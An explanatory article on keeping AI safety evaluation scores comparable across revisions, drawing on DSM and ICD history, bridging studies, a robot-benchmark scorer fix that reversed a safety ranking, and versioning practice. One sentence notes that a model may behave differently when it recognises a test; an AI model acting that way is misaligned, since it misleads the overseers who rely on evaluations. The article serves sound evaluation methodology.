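# Keeping AI safety evaluation results comparable when the criteria change: lessons from the DSM and ICD

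## The two manuals, AI safety evaluations, and what "comparable" means

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) are the two main standards psychiatrists use to name and count mental disorders. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM, and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the ICD, which covers every kind of disease. Both have gone through many editions, and a new edition can move people into or out of a diagnosis even when their health hasn't changed. Epidemiologists, who study the frequency and causes of illness in populations, have spent decades working out how to compare figures from before and after such a change.

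AI safety evaluations now have a similar problem. They test whether an AI model can do dangerous things or tends to do them, and the people who run them revise them often. If a model failed 4% of last year's test and its successor fails 7% of this year's, the successor may be less safe, or the test may be stricter.

### Who uses the manuals, and when the editions changed

Clinicians in the United States and much of the world use the DSM to make diagnoses, and courts, schools and insurers also rely on it. The American Psychiatric Association's *What is the DSM?* describes three components of the manual: a classification that gives every disorder a code, a set of diagnostic criteria for each disorder, and descriptive text on matters such as prevalence and course. Criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a case counts. In the DSM, they consist of symptoms to assess and other conditions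 to rule out. The codes come from the ICD, so American psychiatrists who diagnose with the DSM still bill and report in ICD categories.

The ICD has a broader purpose. Governments use it to record causes of death and the illnesses people see doctors about, and WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* also lists billing, disease surveillance and health policy among its uses. The United States uses the international edition for death certificates and a more detailed national version, the "clinical modification" or ICD-CM, for the records of living patients.

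| Edition | Date | Main change, or where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-III | 1980 | Explicit criteria for each disorder |
| DSM-III-R | 1987 | End of the hierarchy among diagnoses |
| DSM-IV | 1994 | "Clinically significant distress or impairment" as a requirement across the manual |
| DSM-IV-TR | 2000 | New text, almost the same criteria |
| DSM-5 | 2013 | End of the five-part ("multi-axial") diagnosis |
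| DSM-5-TR | 2022 | One new diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder, and some clarified criteria |
| ICD-9 | 1979 | US deaths until 1998; US clinical records until September 2015 |
| ICD-10 | 1993 | US deaths from 1999; US clinical records from October 2015 |
| ICD-11 | 2022 | In force internationally, with adoption country by country |

Some of these changes mattered more than it might seem. Under the hierarchy in DSM-III, one diagnosis could exclude another. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) reports that after DSM-III-R dropped the hierarchy, epidemiologists found a sharp increase in people with several disorders at once.

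Editions also overlap in time. From 1999 to 2015 the United States used ICD-10 to classify deaths and ICD-9 to classify living patients' diagnoses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, complained in its background note *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition* that this ruled out direct comparison between the two sets of data. According to the CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, Clinical Modification (ICD–CM)*, the clinical switch came on 1 October 2015. It brought nearly five times as many diagnosis codes. The overlap continues abroad. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 132 countries are at various stages of implementing ICD-11, and WHO lets countries stay with ICD-10 for as long as they need.

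In *International Classification of Diseases (ICD)*, the CDC warns that new revisions usually cause major disruptions in the time series of death statistics. Statisticians call such a disruption a break in series, meaning that the figures after it no longer measure the same thing as the figures before it. For the 1999 change, statisticians coded the US deaths of 1996 under both revisions to measure the size of the break.

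### From symptoms to a diagnosis to a prevalence figure

In 1957 a group around the Boston psychiatrist Mandel Cohen published early criteria for depression, which Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy (2010) reproduce in *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*. The patient had to report a change of mood and show at least six of ten further symptoms: slow thinking, poor appetite, constipation, insomnia, tiredness, poor concentration, suicidal ideas, weight loss, less interest in sex, and a group of signs of agitation such as pacing and hand-wringing. Six is the threshold, the count at which a result triggers a label. The lead author, Cassidy, replied "It sounded about right" when a researcher asked years later why the number was six.

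Psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis started from this list when they wrote the Feighner criteria, published in 1972 and named after John Feighner, the trainee who prompted the work. They dropped constipation, since most constipated people are not depressed. They added guilt or self-reproach, widened insomnia to include sleeping too much, and merged poor appetite and weight loss into one item. An imaginary patient has low mood, poor appetite, weight loss, constipation, insomnia, tiredness and poor concentration. She has six symptoms on the 1957 list, which makes her a case, but only four on the revised list, so whether she still counts as depressed depends on the revised list's threshold.

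Prevalence is the share of a population that has a disorder at a given time. To estimate it, a survey team applies the criteria to each person in a sample and divides the number of cases by the sample size. The estimate depends on how many symptoms the criteria require. If 80 people in a sample of 1,000 have six or more symptoms and another 30 have exactly five, lowering the threshold from six to five raises estimated prevalence from 8% to 11%.

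Counts of hospital patients are a different quantity, although for a long time they were the only figures collected regularly. *Some Perspectives on the Role of Biostatistics and Epidemiology* (Kramer, 1975) explains that admissions also depend on what facilities exist and on people's willingness to use them. It quotes an 1858 thought experiment by the English asylum doctors Bucknill and Tuke, who imagined that Scotland put every lunatic to death after five years of failed treatment and England did not. A count of living patients would then make Scotland look much saner than England, even if just as many Scots went mad.

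### Why psychiatrists rewrote the criteria

The ICD is officially revised to keep up with medical science. In psychiatry there was also a more embarrassing reason for revision: doctors disagreed on diagnoses. Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy cite studies from 1949 onward in which two psychiatrists who diagnosed the same patients agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

The disagreement also showed up between countries. Kramer had compared first admissions to mental hospitals and found a much higher rate of schizophrenia in the United States than in England and Wales, and a lower rate of manic-depressive illness. The US National Institute of Mental Health and the Institute of Psychiatry in London then set up what became the US-UK diagnostic project, to learn whether the patients differed or only the diagnoses. The researchers examined a large series of new patients at one New York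 state hospital and another at one London hospital, using the same standard interview and criteria for all of them. They repeated the comparison with samples from all nine state hospitals serving New York and the 18 mental hospitals covering Greater London. Kramer reports that uniform criteria removed most of the difference both times.

Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1970), in *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders*, traced the discrepancy mainly to New York. Hospital staff there tended to diagnose patients of all kinds as schizophrenic, except those with addiction or organic disease. London staff divided similar patients between schizophrenia and affective disorders, which include depression and mania. Some of the gap, however, reflected real clinical differences between the two groups of patients, as Cooper and colleagues concluded about the first pair of hospitals.

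American psychiatry responded with DSM-III. Robert Spitzer, who led the revision, modeled it on the Feighner criteria and extended them to many more disorders. Kawa and Giordano (2012), in *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, describe its explicit rules for including and excluding patients, its minimum durations for symptoms, and the field trials from 1977 to 1979 that checked whether clinicians who used the rules agreed. The number of categories rose from 182 to 265.

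The benefit of the rules is less certain than the textbooks of the 1980s assumed. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) compiled values of kappa, a statistic that equals 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For schizophrenia, kappa was 0.57 in figures that Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss published before DSM-III, 0.81 in the DSM-III field trials and 0.46 in the DSM-5 field trials. Boberg and colleagues also asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases under ICD-10. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, or 0.48 on a scale interpreted like kappa. These studies used different designs, so their results don't form a clear trend, but they give little support to the idea that explicit criteria made diagnosis reliable. The standard for judging agreement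 has also loosened. Spitzer and Fleiss called only values above 0.7 satisfactory, whereas the DSM-5 investigators called 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

Some revisions were made for reasons other than new data or poor agreement. In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association voted to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder, and the seventh printing of DSM-II no longer listed it as one. As a result, the manual no longer classified a very large number of people as mentally ill. Psychiatrists have argued ever since about how such decisions should be made.

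### The parts of an AI safety evaluation

An AI evaluation has six parts, most of which have a rough equivalent in a psychiatric survey. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a model helps with cyberattacks when asked. It writes 500 such requests and a rubric that defines "helps". Software sends the requests to the model and logs the answers, a second AI model marks each answer against the rubric, and the laboratory reports the percentage of requests on which the tested model helped. If that percentage is above 5%, the laboratory adds safeguards before release.

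| Part | In the example | Psychiatric counterpart | A change that makes a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | 500 requests | Interview questions | Replacing 50 requests that have leaked onto the web |
| Criteria | Rubric for "helps" | Symptom list and exclusions | Counting partial help as help |
| Grader | Second AI model | Clinician | Switching to a newer grading model |
| Harness | Software that presents tasks, runs the model and logs its actions | Setting and conduct of the interview | Giving the model web access |
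| Summary statistic | Percentage of requests | Prevalence | Reporting the worst of ten runs instead of the average |
| Threshold | 5% | Six of ten symptoms | Lowering the limit to 3% |

A change to any of the six makes a new version, even if the evaluation keeps its name and still reports a percentage. A new grader is probably the easiest change to overlook, because the tasks and the rubric can stay identical. The US-UK project shows the risk. New York and London both had a category called schizophrenia, but most of the difference between their figures came from the people applying it.

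The comparison between manuals and evaluations is only an analogy, so each method borrowed from one field for the other needs its own test. The analogy can be read in two ways, depending on what counts as the patient. If each answer is a case, the model corresponds to a population and its failure rate to a prevalence, which suits questions about grading. If the model is the patient, the failure rate is more like a symptom count and the finding that it exceeds 5% is the diagnosis, which suits questions about release decisions. Confusing the two readings will lead to misapplying the psychiatric methods, since a threshold of six symptoms sorts individual people and a threshold of 5% sorts whole models.

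The evaluator's job is easier in one way, because a laboratory that has kept an old model can run it again under the new version of an evaluation, while nobody can interview the patients of 1957 again as they were. It is harder in another, because a model may have seen the test questions in training and may behave differently when it recognises a test. The manuals also have owners with recognised authority. WHO's constitution makes the latest revision of the ICD the international standard, but a laboratory can revise its own evaluation at any time.

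### Level, order, trend and decision

"Comparable" can mean several things, and a revision may preserve one kind of comparability but not another. In this section, *s*(*m*) is the score of model *m* under the old version of an evaluation, and *s′*(*m*) is its score under the new one. All comparisons allow for sampling error.

- **Level** survives if each model keeps its score: *s′*(*m*) = *s*(*m*).
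- **Order** survives if the ranking holds: whenever *s*(*a*) > *s*(*b*), also *s′*(*a*) > *s′*(*b*).
- **Trend** survives if the change from an earlier model to a later one stays the same: *s′*(later) − *s′*(earlier) = *s*(later) − *s*(earlier).
- **Decision** survives if each model stays on the same side of the threshold: *s*(*m*) > *T* exactly when *s′*(*m*) > *T′*, where *T* and *T′* are the old and new thresholds.

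Three invented models, released one after another and judged against a limit of 5%, show how these come apart.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Revision with a stricter rubric | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Revision with new tasks | 4% | 3% | 12% |

The stricter rubric adds three points to every score. The models' order and the trend stay the same, but the higher scores push model B over the limit although its behaviour has not changed. The laboratory could restore the old decision by raising the limit to 8%. With the new tasks, the order of A and B reverses and the rise between them becomes a fall, but all three decisions stay the same. Whether a trend is preserved also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Under the stricter rubric, the rise from A to C is still eight points, but it is now a threefold increase instead of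 a ninefold one.

Two diagnostic standards can give similar rates in one period and still show different trends. Kuriansky, Deming and Gurland (1974) reviewed the cases of 128 patients of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, half from 1932–1941 and half from 1947–1956. The hospital's own doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia in 28% of the first group and 77% of the second. Sixteen American-trained psychiatrists who rediagnosed the cases found 42% and 47%, almost no change. A British-trained psychiatrist found 31% and 19%, a decline. Someone who compared the hospital's diagnoses with the British psychiatrist's for the first period alone would have seen 28% and 31%, and might well have concluded that the two standards were interchangeable.

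Kuriansky and colleagues suspected that clear-cut cases had become rarer and ambiguous ones more common, so doctors with a broad concept of schizophrenia had more patients to apply it to. This remains a conjecture because the study had only 64 patients per period and a single British-trained rater. If they were right, the gap between two sets of criteria depends on the mix of cases, so a single measurement of it can't be used to correct all later results. The gap could also change for AI models if newer ones give more borderline answers than older ones did.

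The US-UK project concerned order, and New York's large lead over London in schizophrenia diagnoses mostly disappeared under common criteria. Decisions are different again because a threshold discards most of the information in a score. Under the 1957 rule, a patient with six symptoms and a patient with nine received the same diagnosis. A small shift in scoring therefore changes only the decisions about subjects near the threshold, and its practical effect depends on how many there are. If a laboratory's models all score between 4% and 6% and the limit is 5%, an average shift of one percentage point could reverse half of its release decisions.

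## Deciding whether a revision breaks comparability

Most revisions of the manuals and of AI evaluations combine a few basic kinds of change. Planners can identify which kinds a revision includes, and which comparisons each could break, before they measure anything.

### Kinds of revision and what each puts at risk

Revisers clarify wording to make a rule easier to apply, without meaning to change who meets it. DSM-5-TR did this for some criteria, and a laboratory might replace "gives useful help" in a rubric with "gives help that a novice could act on". If graders already read the old phrase that way, the change preserves all four kinds of comparability. If some graders didn't, the level shifts. When the grader is an AI model, the rubric is part of its prompt. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn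 that even small changes to prompts may substantially alter safety judgments. They recommend recording the exact prompts, rubrics and grading model version.

A revision to an AI evaluation can move the threshold for releasing a model or the threshold for counting a single answer as a failure. If a laboratory lowers its release limit from a 5% failure rate to 3%, the measured failure rates stay the same and only decisions change. If it lowers the threshold for a failed answer from "complete instructions" to "at least one usable step", failure rates rise. The ranking of the models can then change too, because the revision adds more failures for a model that often gives fragments than for one that either refuses or complies in full. DSM-5 similarly lowered the threshold for diagnosing individual patients when it reduced the binges required for bulimia and binge eating disorder from two a week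 to one.

Adding or dropping a criterion affects only the cases it applies to. As an article in The Conversation recounts, DSM-5 removed the rule that a recently bereaved person could not be diagnosed with depression. How much this raises a depression rate depends on how many people in the sample have recently lost someone. The change can therefore distort trends as well as levels, since the gap between DSM-IV and DSM-5 figures would probably widen after a deadly epidemic. Similarly, if an AI rubric no longer penalised harmful answers that included a safety warning, it would favour models that add warnings and could change how the models rank.

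Merging or splitting categories breaks the data series for the individual categories, even if their combined total stays comparable. DSM-5 merged substance abuse and substance dependence into one disorder, so neither has its own DSM-5 figure. Moving a disorder to another group makes the group totals harder to compare. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* gives the example of separation anxiety disorder, which DSM-5 moved to the anxiety disorders. Splitting may explain most of the growth in the number of DSM diagnoses. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* counts 106 diagnoses in DSM-I and 365 in DSM-IV-TR, and cites Zimmerman and Spitzer's view that almost all of the increase came from describing forms of illness more specifically.

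Splitting a category can also change decisions in an AI evaluation. Suppose a model helps with 24 of 500 cyberattack requests, or 4.8%, and the limit is 5%. The laboratory then divides the requests into two categories of 250 and applies the limit to each. If 20 of the 24 requests the model helped with are in one category, its rate there is 8% and it now fails, although no grader has changed a verdict.

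A change in the rule for choosing between categories is easy to miss because every category keeps its definition. DSM-III-R made this kind of change when it ended the diagnostic hierarchy. An AI evaluation might first file each harmful answer under its most serious category and later file it under every category that fits. The figures for individual categories would then rise, breaking their trends, while the total number of harmful answers stayed the same.

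Finally, maintainers may fix a grader that was applying the criteria wrongly. The mistaken results remain on record, and the fix shifts the overall level of scores by as much as the mistakes did. If the mistakes mostly affected certain models, the ranking of models and the decisions based on their scores can change as well.

### Why reading the text does not reveal the size of the effect

The wording of a revision is a poor basis for estimating how much it will change the figures. Two studies of DSM revisions show why. In one, researchers judged the criteria by reading them, and in the other, they compared how many people met them.

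In *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, Boysen classified each change to the criteria of 81 disorders as more inclusive or more exclusive, based on how many people could theoretically meet the new wording. The criteria became more inclusive for 63% of the disorders and in every edition as a whole, and most types of revision had the same effect. From this result alone, one would expect more people to be diagnosed with each new edition.

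*Diagnostic inflation in the DSM* (Fabiano and Haslam, 2020) reviewed 123 studies that each diagnosed the same people under two consecutive editions, from DSM-III to DSM-5. The studies yielded 476 risk ratios, each the rate of a diagnosis under the later edition divided by its rate under the earlier one. A disorder that goes from 10% of a sample to 15% has a ratio of 1.5. The average ratio was 1.0, and increases were no more common than decreases.

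The researchers' account in The Conversation gives averages of 1.11 for DSM-III-R, 0.95 for DSM-IV and 1.01 for DSM-5. None differed reliably from 1, but the rates of some diagnoses did change significantly. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and autism were diagnosed more often with DSM-III-R, as were generalised anxiety disorder and several eating disorders with DSM-5. A similar number of disorders were diagnosed less often, including autism under DSM-5. A long series of autism figures therefore spans one revision that raised them and another that lowered them, and an average of 1.0 across all disorders cannot be used to correct for those changes.

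The two findings are compatible because Boysen counted changes to the text, while Fabiano and Haslam counted diagnoses. Suppose 100 people in a sample meet the old criteria for a disorder. The new edition accepts another form of one symptom, which adds two people, and shortens the minimum duration, which adds three. It also requires impairment at work or at home, which removes five. A reader would probably call the revision inclusive because two of the three changes widen the definition, but the number of people diagnosed is still 100.

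Fabiano and Haslam compared disorders that existed in both editions, so their average leaves out entirely new diagnoses, which they agree have expanded the range of conditions the manual covers. The average also depends on whom the original researchers chose to study. Many people in a hospital sample are far above any threshold, so loosening a criterion adds few diagnoses. The same change could add many more in the general population, where mild cases are common. The average of 1.0 is good evidence against a general inflation of diagnoses in the samples studied, but it can't rule out inflation among people who have never seen a psychiatrist.

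Even when a revision clearly lowers a threshold, the effect can vary between samples. *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* applied DSM-IV and DSM-5 to the same group of about 100 people with obesity. DSM-5 requires less frequent binges, but the number with bulimia stayed at two and the number with binge eating disorder at nine. Only the residual category for other eating disorders grew, from 18 to 21, which raised the total from 29 to 32. These three extra cases were enough to change one conclusion, because people with an eating disorder had significantly higher depression scores than the others under DSM-IV (*P* = 0.005), but under DSM-5 the difference did not meet the researchers' cut-off for significance (*P* = 0.014).

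### A "non-breaking" fix that reversed a safety ranking

VLA-Arena is a benchmark and public leaderboard for vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. It reports how often each model completes its tasks and an average safety cost per attempt. The scoring software adds 10 points to the cost whenever it detects certain events, such as the robot's gripper touching an obstacle or an object falling over. Users read a lower cost as a sign of a safer model.

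On 5 July 2026 the maintainers adopted a rewrite of this software that was labelled "Bug fix (non-breaking change which fixes an issue)", and they did not document what had changed in the safety checks. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) scored the same recordings of robots with the old and new versions and found that the ranking of two models reversed.

Most of the trouble came from the check for falls. The old version compared each object with a stored starting position, which was often wrong. In tasks with moving obstacles, the software gave each object a random position and rotation, saved these as the starting position, and then replaced the scene with a fixed layout without updating the saved values. As a result, a typical teapot seemed to have turned 38 to 102 degrees before the robot did anything. A second bug, in the order of the numbers that describe a rotation, made the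 check report a fall at about 11 degrees instead of 29. In tasks with stationary obstacles, the stored position was about 7 cm too high. Because any drop of more than 5 cm counted as a fall, objects seemed to fall as soon as they settled into place.

Jiang isolated the fault with a robot that never moved. Each trial checked one object during one run, and since nothing had disturbed the objects, the correct number of falls was zero. The old version reported 3,303 falls in 5,720 trials, including 1,352 of the 1,560 trials with teapots and all 1,950 trials with objects in the stationary-obstacle tasks. The new version reported none. It avoids the problem by checking only whether an object has tilted by more than 30 degrees, although the wrong starting positions are still in the code.

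The old version checked for falls only when the robot had completed its task, so models that succeeded more often had more of these false falls. The table compares two models, π0 and SmolVLA, on the easiest set of tasks with moving obstacles.

| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 500 | 600 |
| Tasks completed | 89% | 36% |
| Average safety cost, old version | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Average safety cost, new version | 1.1 | 15.3 |

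π0 seems more dangerous under the old version, while SmolVLA seems more dangerous under the new one, by a wide margin. When Jiang left the fall check out of the old score, the difference between the models shrank to 0.15 points, which is within sampling error. The revision changed both the level of the scores and the ranking of the models, so anyone who had chosen a robot controller by its safety cost would have had to reverse the choice.

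The repaired version isn't necessarily a good measure of safety either. It penalises falls in failed attempts and adds up contact penalties step by step, so models that fail tend to score worse. Almost all of the new gap between π0 and SmolVLA comes from failed attempts, and Jiang accepts neither ranking as valid. The evidence for a reversal is also narrow. Jiang confirmed it with fresh runs for this pair and, less robustly, for a second pair on the same tasks. The false penalties appeared as predicted at the next level of difficulty, but Jiang does not claim that the reversal carries over.

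The fault nevertheless affects much of the leaderboard. In one group of tasks, a quirk of the old version makes the safety cost exactly ten times the success rate, and 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries fit this pattern. The old version probably produced those 26 entries, though the match doesn't prove it, and nobody had rescored them by the time of the audit. Jiang estimates that without the false falls, at least six pairs of entries would swap places on the easiest moving-obstacle tasks. The downloadable package still contains the faulty check, as do 14 of the 18 copies other developers keep on GitHub.

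A better label would have warned users but would not have prevented the reversal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that even an announced re-grading of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, reversed 4 of 136 pairwise orderings.

### What version labels and release notes can tell users

The VLA-Arena label may have been correct by the usual standard of software developers, who call a change non-breaking if other people's programs still run afterwards, even if scores change. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* separates changes that affect results from changes that affect how users run an evaluation. Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 evaluations for Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute. Each evaluation has a version such as 3-B. Maintainers raise the number when a change could make results for the same model non-comparable,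 for instance when they alter the dataset, the prompt or the scoring, or fix a bug that affects results. They raise the letter when users may have to change the commands they use to run the evaluation. Under this rule, the VLA-Arena fix would have required a new number, whether or not it required a new letter.

The collection has a separate version number, which follows the usual software convention. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* lists fixes to scorers and datasets under "patch", the smallest of its three kinds of update. Someone who checks only this number could install a seemingly trivial update and lose comparability with last month's results.

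Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, as an example. In February 2026 it went from version 3-A to 4-B, mainly because the time limit for each task rose to six minutes. In the guide's illustrative figures, GPT-4o scores 0.909 under version 3 and GPT-5 scores 0.955 under version 4, an apparent gain of 0.046. With the longer time limit, GPT-4o scores 0.920, and the gain falls to 0.035. The standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.07, so neither gain would be convincing. The guide's two remedies are to run the old model under the new version or the new model under the old one, and both can be expensive.

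*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on 108 long computer tasks, has a stricter rule. Its maintainers want users to compare results only within one release. The paper describes a manifest for each official release, a file that records the exact versions of the tasks, the simulated websites, the test software and the operating-system images. To correct anything, the maintainers issue a new manifest and leave the old one unchanged. Such a manifest would have prevented the confusion over VLA-Arena, where users could not tell which version had produced an entry. The drawback is that every release starts a new series of results, even if it only repairs one website.

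Other benchmarks limit the loss of comparability by describing more precisely what changed. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning in power grids, gives new version numbers only to the parts that a revision affects. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, had six releases between July and October 2026. According to its release table, a score is comparable only with scores from the same version or from a later one that only added models. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 only added models, so their scores are comparable with those of version 1.2. In version 1.4.1 the maintainers corrected the answer to a question on rheumatic fever and re-scored the stored replies.

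Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, provide something close to a decision rule. Their benchmark tests software that detects malicious "skills", which are installable packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. They list maintenance events in advance, with the action each requires:

| Event | Required action | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer documentation | Entry in the change log | Remain directly comparable |
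| Corrected label or content | New release and recalculated scores | Stay tied to the old release |
| Added or removed data source | New release that lists the difference | Stay tied to the old release |
| Redesigned test protocol | New protocol version, with the old one kept available | Keep their original meaning |
| New detector on the leaderboard | Record of its configuration | Unaffected |

A list like this is valuable because the maintainers wrote it before they had a particular fix to defend. But neither the list nor the other rules require them to find out how much a correction changed the results. Users learn that two figures may not be comparable, but not whether the correction changed a score by a tenth of a point or reversed a ranking.

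Results with the same version number can also fail to be comparable. According to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, results are comparable when their logs share the same task version, but this holds only if everything outside the task also stayed the same. If the company behind the grading model updates it, two runs with the same task version can have different graders. This is a good reason to record the grader separately, as Yu and colleagues advise.

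### Choosing between a new version, a warning and a bridging study

In a bridging study, evaluators score the same cases under the old and new criteria. Fabiano and Haslam pooled studies that did this with patients, and Jiang did it with recordings of robots. Of the three responses, only a bridging study measures the effect of a revision. It also takes the most work, so the table below requires it only where the figures could change and nobody can calculate the change from existing results.

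| Change | New version? | Warning to users? | Bridging study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only, or a new model on the leaderboard | No | No | No |
| Clarified wording in the criteria | Yes | If verdicts change | On a sample first, then in full if verdicts change |
| Different release limit | For the decision rule only | Yes, about decisions | No, apply the new limit to the old scores |
| Different bar for a single case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
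| Criterion added or dropped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Categories merged | Yes | Yes, about category figures | No, if the old records show which cases were in both |
| Categories split, or a new rule for choosing between them | Yes | Yes, about category figures | Yes |
| Repaired grader | Yes | Yes, with a list of affected results | Yes |
| New tasks, prompts or time limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, with old models run again |

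The table assigns a new version to any change that could affect a verdict, because adding a version number takes almost no effort and the person who makes a fix is badly placed to judge whether it is harmless. If this would produce so many versions that users stop paying attention, maintainers can collect several small fixes and release them together. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* reports a similar concern from Jablensky and Kendell, who warned that changing the manuals' definitions confuses clinicians, makes the relevance of earlier research uncertain and forces costly revisions of diagnostic interviews. Their concern is about changing the definitions rather than labelling the changes, and leaving a change unlabelled makes the uncertainty worse.

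*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes running a set of "anchor" models under both versions of an AI evaluation. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking holds, maintainers can present the two versions as a linked series and publish the evidence for the link. Otherwise, they should treat the versions as separate. The paper adds that safety evaluations need further study. Even when two versions are linked, maintainers still have to decide whether the release limit should move with the scores.

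Maintainers can often catch a bad grader before they pay for any of this. Jiang's test with the stationary robot ran on ordinary processors and needed no AI model. A similar check for a test of cyberattack help would give the grader a few hundred plain refusals and a few hundred blank answers, none of which should count as help. A grader that fails this check isn't ready for release under any version number. Passing doesn't rule out mistakes on borderline answers.

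## Keeping raw records so that old cases can be scored again

A bridging study needs cases that can be scored again, but many archives hold only the final labels. A label such as "alcohol abuse", "no disorder", "refused" or "failed" summarizes several observations, and nobody can recover them from the label.

Alcohol diagnoses show why. DSM-IV required at least one of four criteria for abuse and at least three of another seven for dependence. The merged disorder in DSM-5 requires two from a combined list of eleven. Here are four invented drinkers:

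| Drinker | Criteria met | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No disorder | No disorder |
| B | Two for dependence: tolerance, failed attempts to cut down | No disorder | Alcohol use disorder |
| C | One for abuse: drink-driving | Abuse | No disorder |
| D | Two for abuse: drink-driving, missed work | Abuse | Alcohol use disorder |

If an archive holds only the DSM-IV diagnoses, A can't be told apart from B, or C from D, so no conversion rule can give all four the right DSM-5 diagnosis. A statistician could still estimate how many people in a large group would change category, but couldn't identify them. If the archive holds each person's answers to the questions, a few lines of code can work out the new diagnoses.

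Verdicts on AI answers lose information in the same way. Suppose a laboratory has stored only that a model "did not help" with 476 of 500 cyberattack requests, and then decides that one usable step counts as help. Without the answers, it can't tell which of the 476 contained such a step. A transcript holds more than a survey's data file, because it includes everything the model wrote and not just replies to set questions. The laboratory can apply new criteria or a new grader to old transcripts, but it has to run the model again to learn how it would have behaved with different tasks, prompts or tools.

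### What a decade of drug survey answers could and could not show

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) sponsors the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which interviews about 68,000 people aged 12 or older in the United States each year. The survey stored people's answers on each DSM-IV criterion, so when DSM-5 came out in 2013, SAMHSA had years of records that it could score again.

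SAMHSA's *National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH)* (2019) lists the gaps in the records item by item. The questionnaire did not cover craving (a strong urge to use a substance) or a set of cannabis withdrawal symptoms, both of which DSM-5 had added. It had also never asked whether people took a substance to avoid withdrawal, although this counted under both editions of the DSM.

SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016) re-scored the answers from 2002 to 2012 as far as possible. It left out legal problems, a criterion that DSM-5 had dropped, and counted everyone who met at least two of the remaining ten. The re-scoring raised the share of the population with an alcohol use disorder in the past year from 7.4% to 8.5%. More people's diagnoses changed than the net rise of 1.1 points suggests. About 2.4% of the population resembled drinker B and gained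 a diagnosis, which implies that about 1.3% lost theirs.

The missing question on craving created much more uncertainty. Up to 8.7% of the population met exactly one criterion and would have crossed the threshold if they also had cravings. The stored answers alone therefore put the DSM-5 rate anywhere between 8.5% and 17.2%. The analysts had to use other surveys to narrow the range. In one national survey, only 4.1% of the people who met a single criterion also reported craving, which would add about 0.4 points to the rate of 8.5%. But the surveys that had asked about craving were 10 to 20 years old and had left out adolescents. Studies that compared the two editions directly gave conflicting results. The switch to DSM-5 raised the rate of alcohol use disorder by 62% in an Australian sample and lowered it by about a fifth in a Dutch one.

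SAMHSA concluded that its DSM-IV figures might understate substance use disorders as DSM-5 defined them. The risk of misclassifying people was highest for alcohol, hallucinogens and prescription pain relievers. The analysts thought they could infer nothing about cannabis with certainty, because data on both craving and withdrawal were missing.

The survey's measure of major depressive episodes needed almost no correction, partly by luck. The survey had never applied the bereavement exclusion, which DSM-5 removed. SAMHSA's *When did NSDUH make the change from DSM-IV to DSM-5* gives 2017 as the year this measure moved to DSM-5.

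The survey's estimate of mental illness in general was harder to update because it came from a statistical model. SAMHSA explains that clinicians interviewed a subsample of adults between 2008 and 2012 and diagnosed them under DSM-IV. Analysts then fitted a model that predicted serious mental illness from the distress, disability, depression, suicidal thoughts and age recorded for everyone in the main survey. Running this model again on old answers would only reproduce DSM-IV diagnoses. DSM-5 had also dropped the 100-point scale of functioning that the clinicians used to decide whether an illness was serious. SAMHSA expected the model to miss some people who were ill by DSM-5 standards, but could not correct this from the old records.

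Fitting a DSM-5 model required new interviews, which clinicians carried out as part of the 2023 and 2024 surveys. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, analysts used these interviews to fit the model, then applied it to every adult respondent from 2021 to 2025. Estimates for 2021 to 2024 may therefore differ from those the agency first published, but all five years now follow one standard. If the agency had not kept earlier respondents' answers to the questions the model uses, it could have applied the model only to new respondents.

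### The switch to DSM-5 in 2020

For substance use disorders, SAMHSA had to write the missing questions. Outside experts reviewed drafts in 2015, and interviewers then tested them with 54 people, asking how they understood the wording. The questions about craving and cannabis withdrawal worked well, but most participants found the question about avoiding withdrawal confusing.

SAMHSA then postponed the change. It gives three reasons: reviewers and earlier tests had also found faults in the old questions, new questions would break the trend, and a partial break in 2015 was still recent. An expert panel reviewed all the questions in 2017, and another round of test interviews followed. SAMHSA planned to validate the result against clinical interviews in 2020 and introduce the full redesign in 2025.

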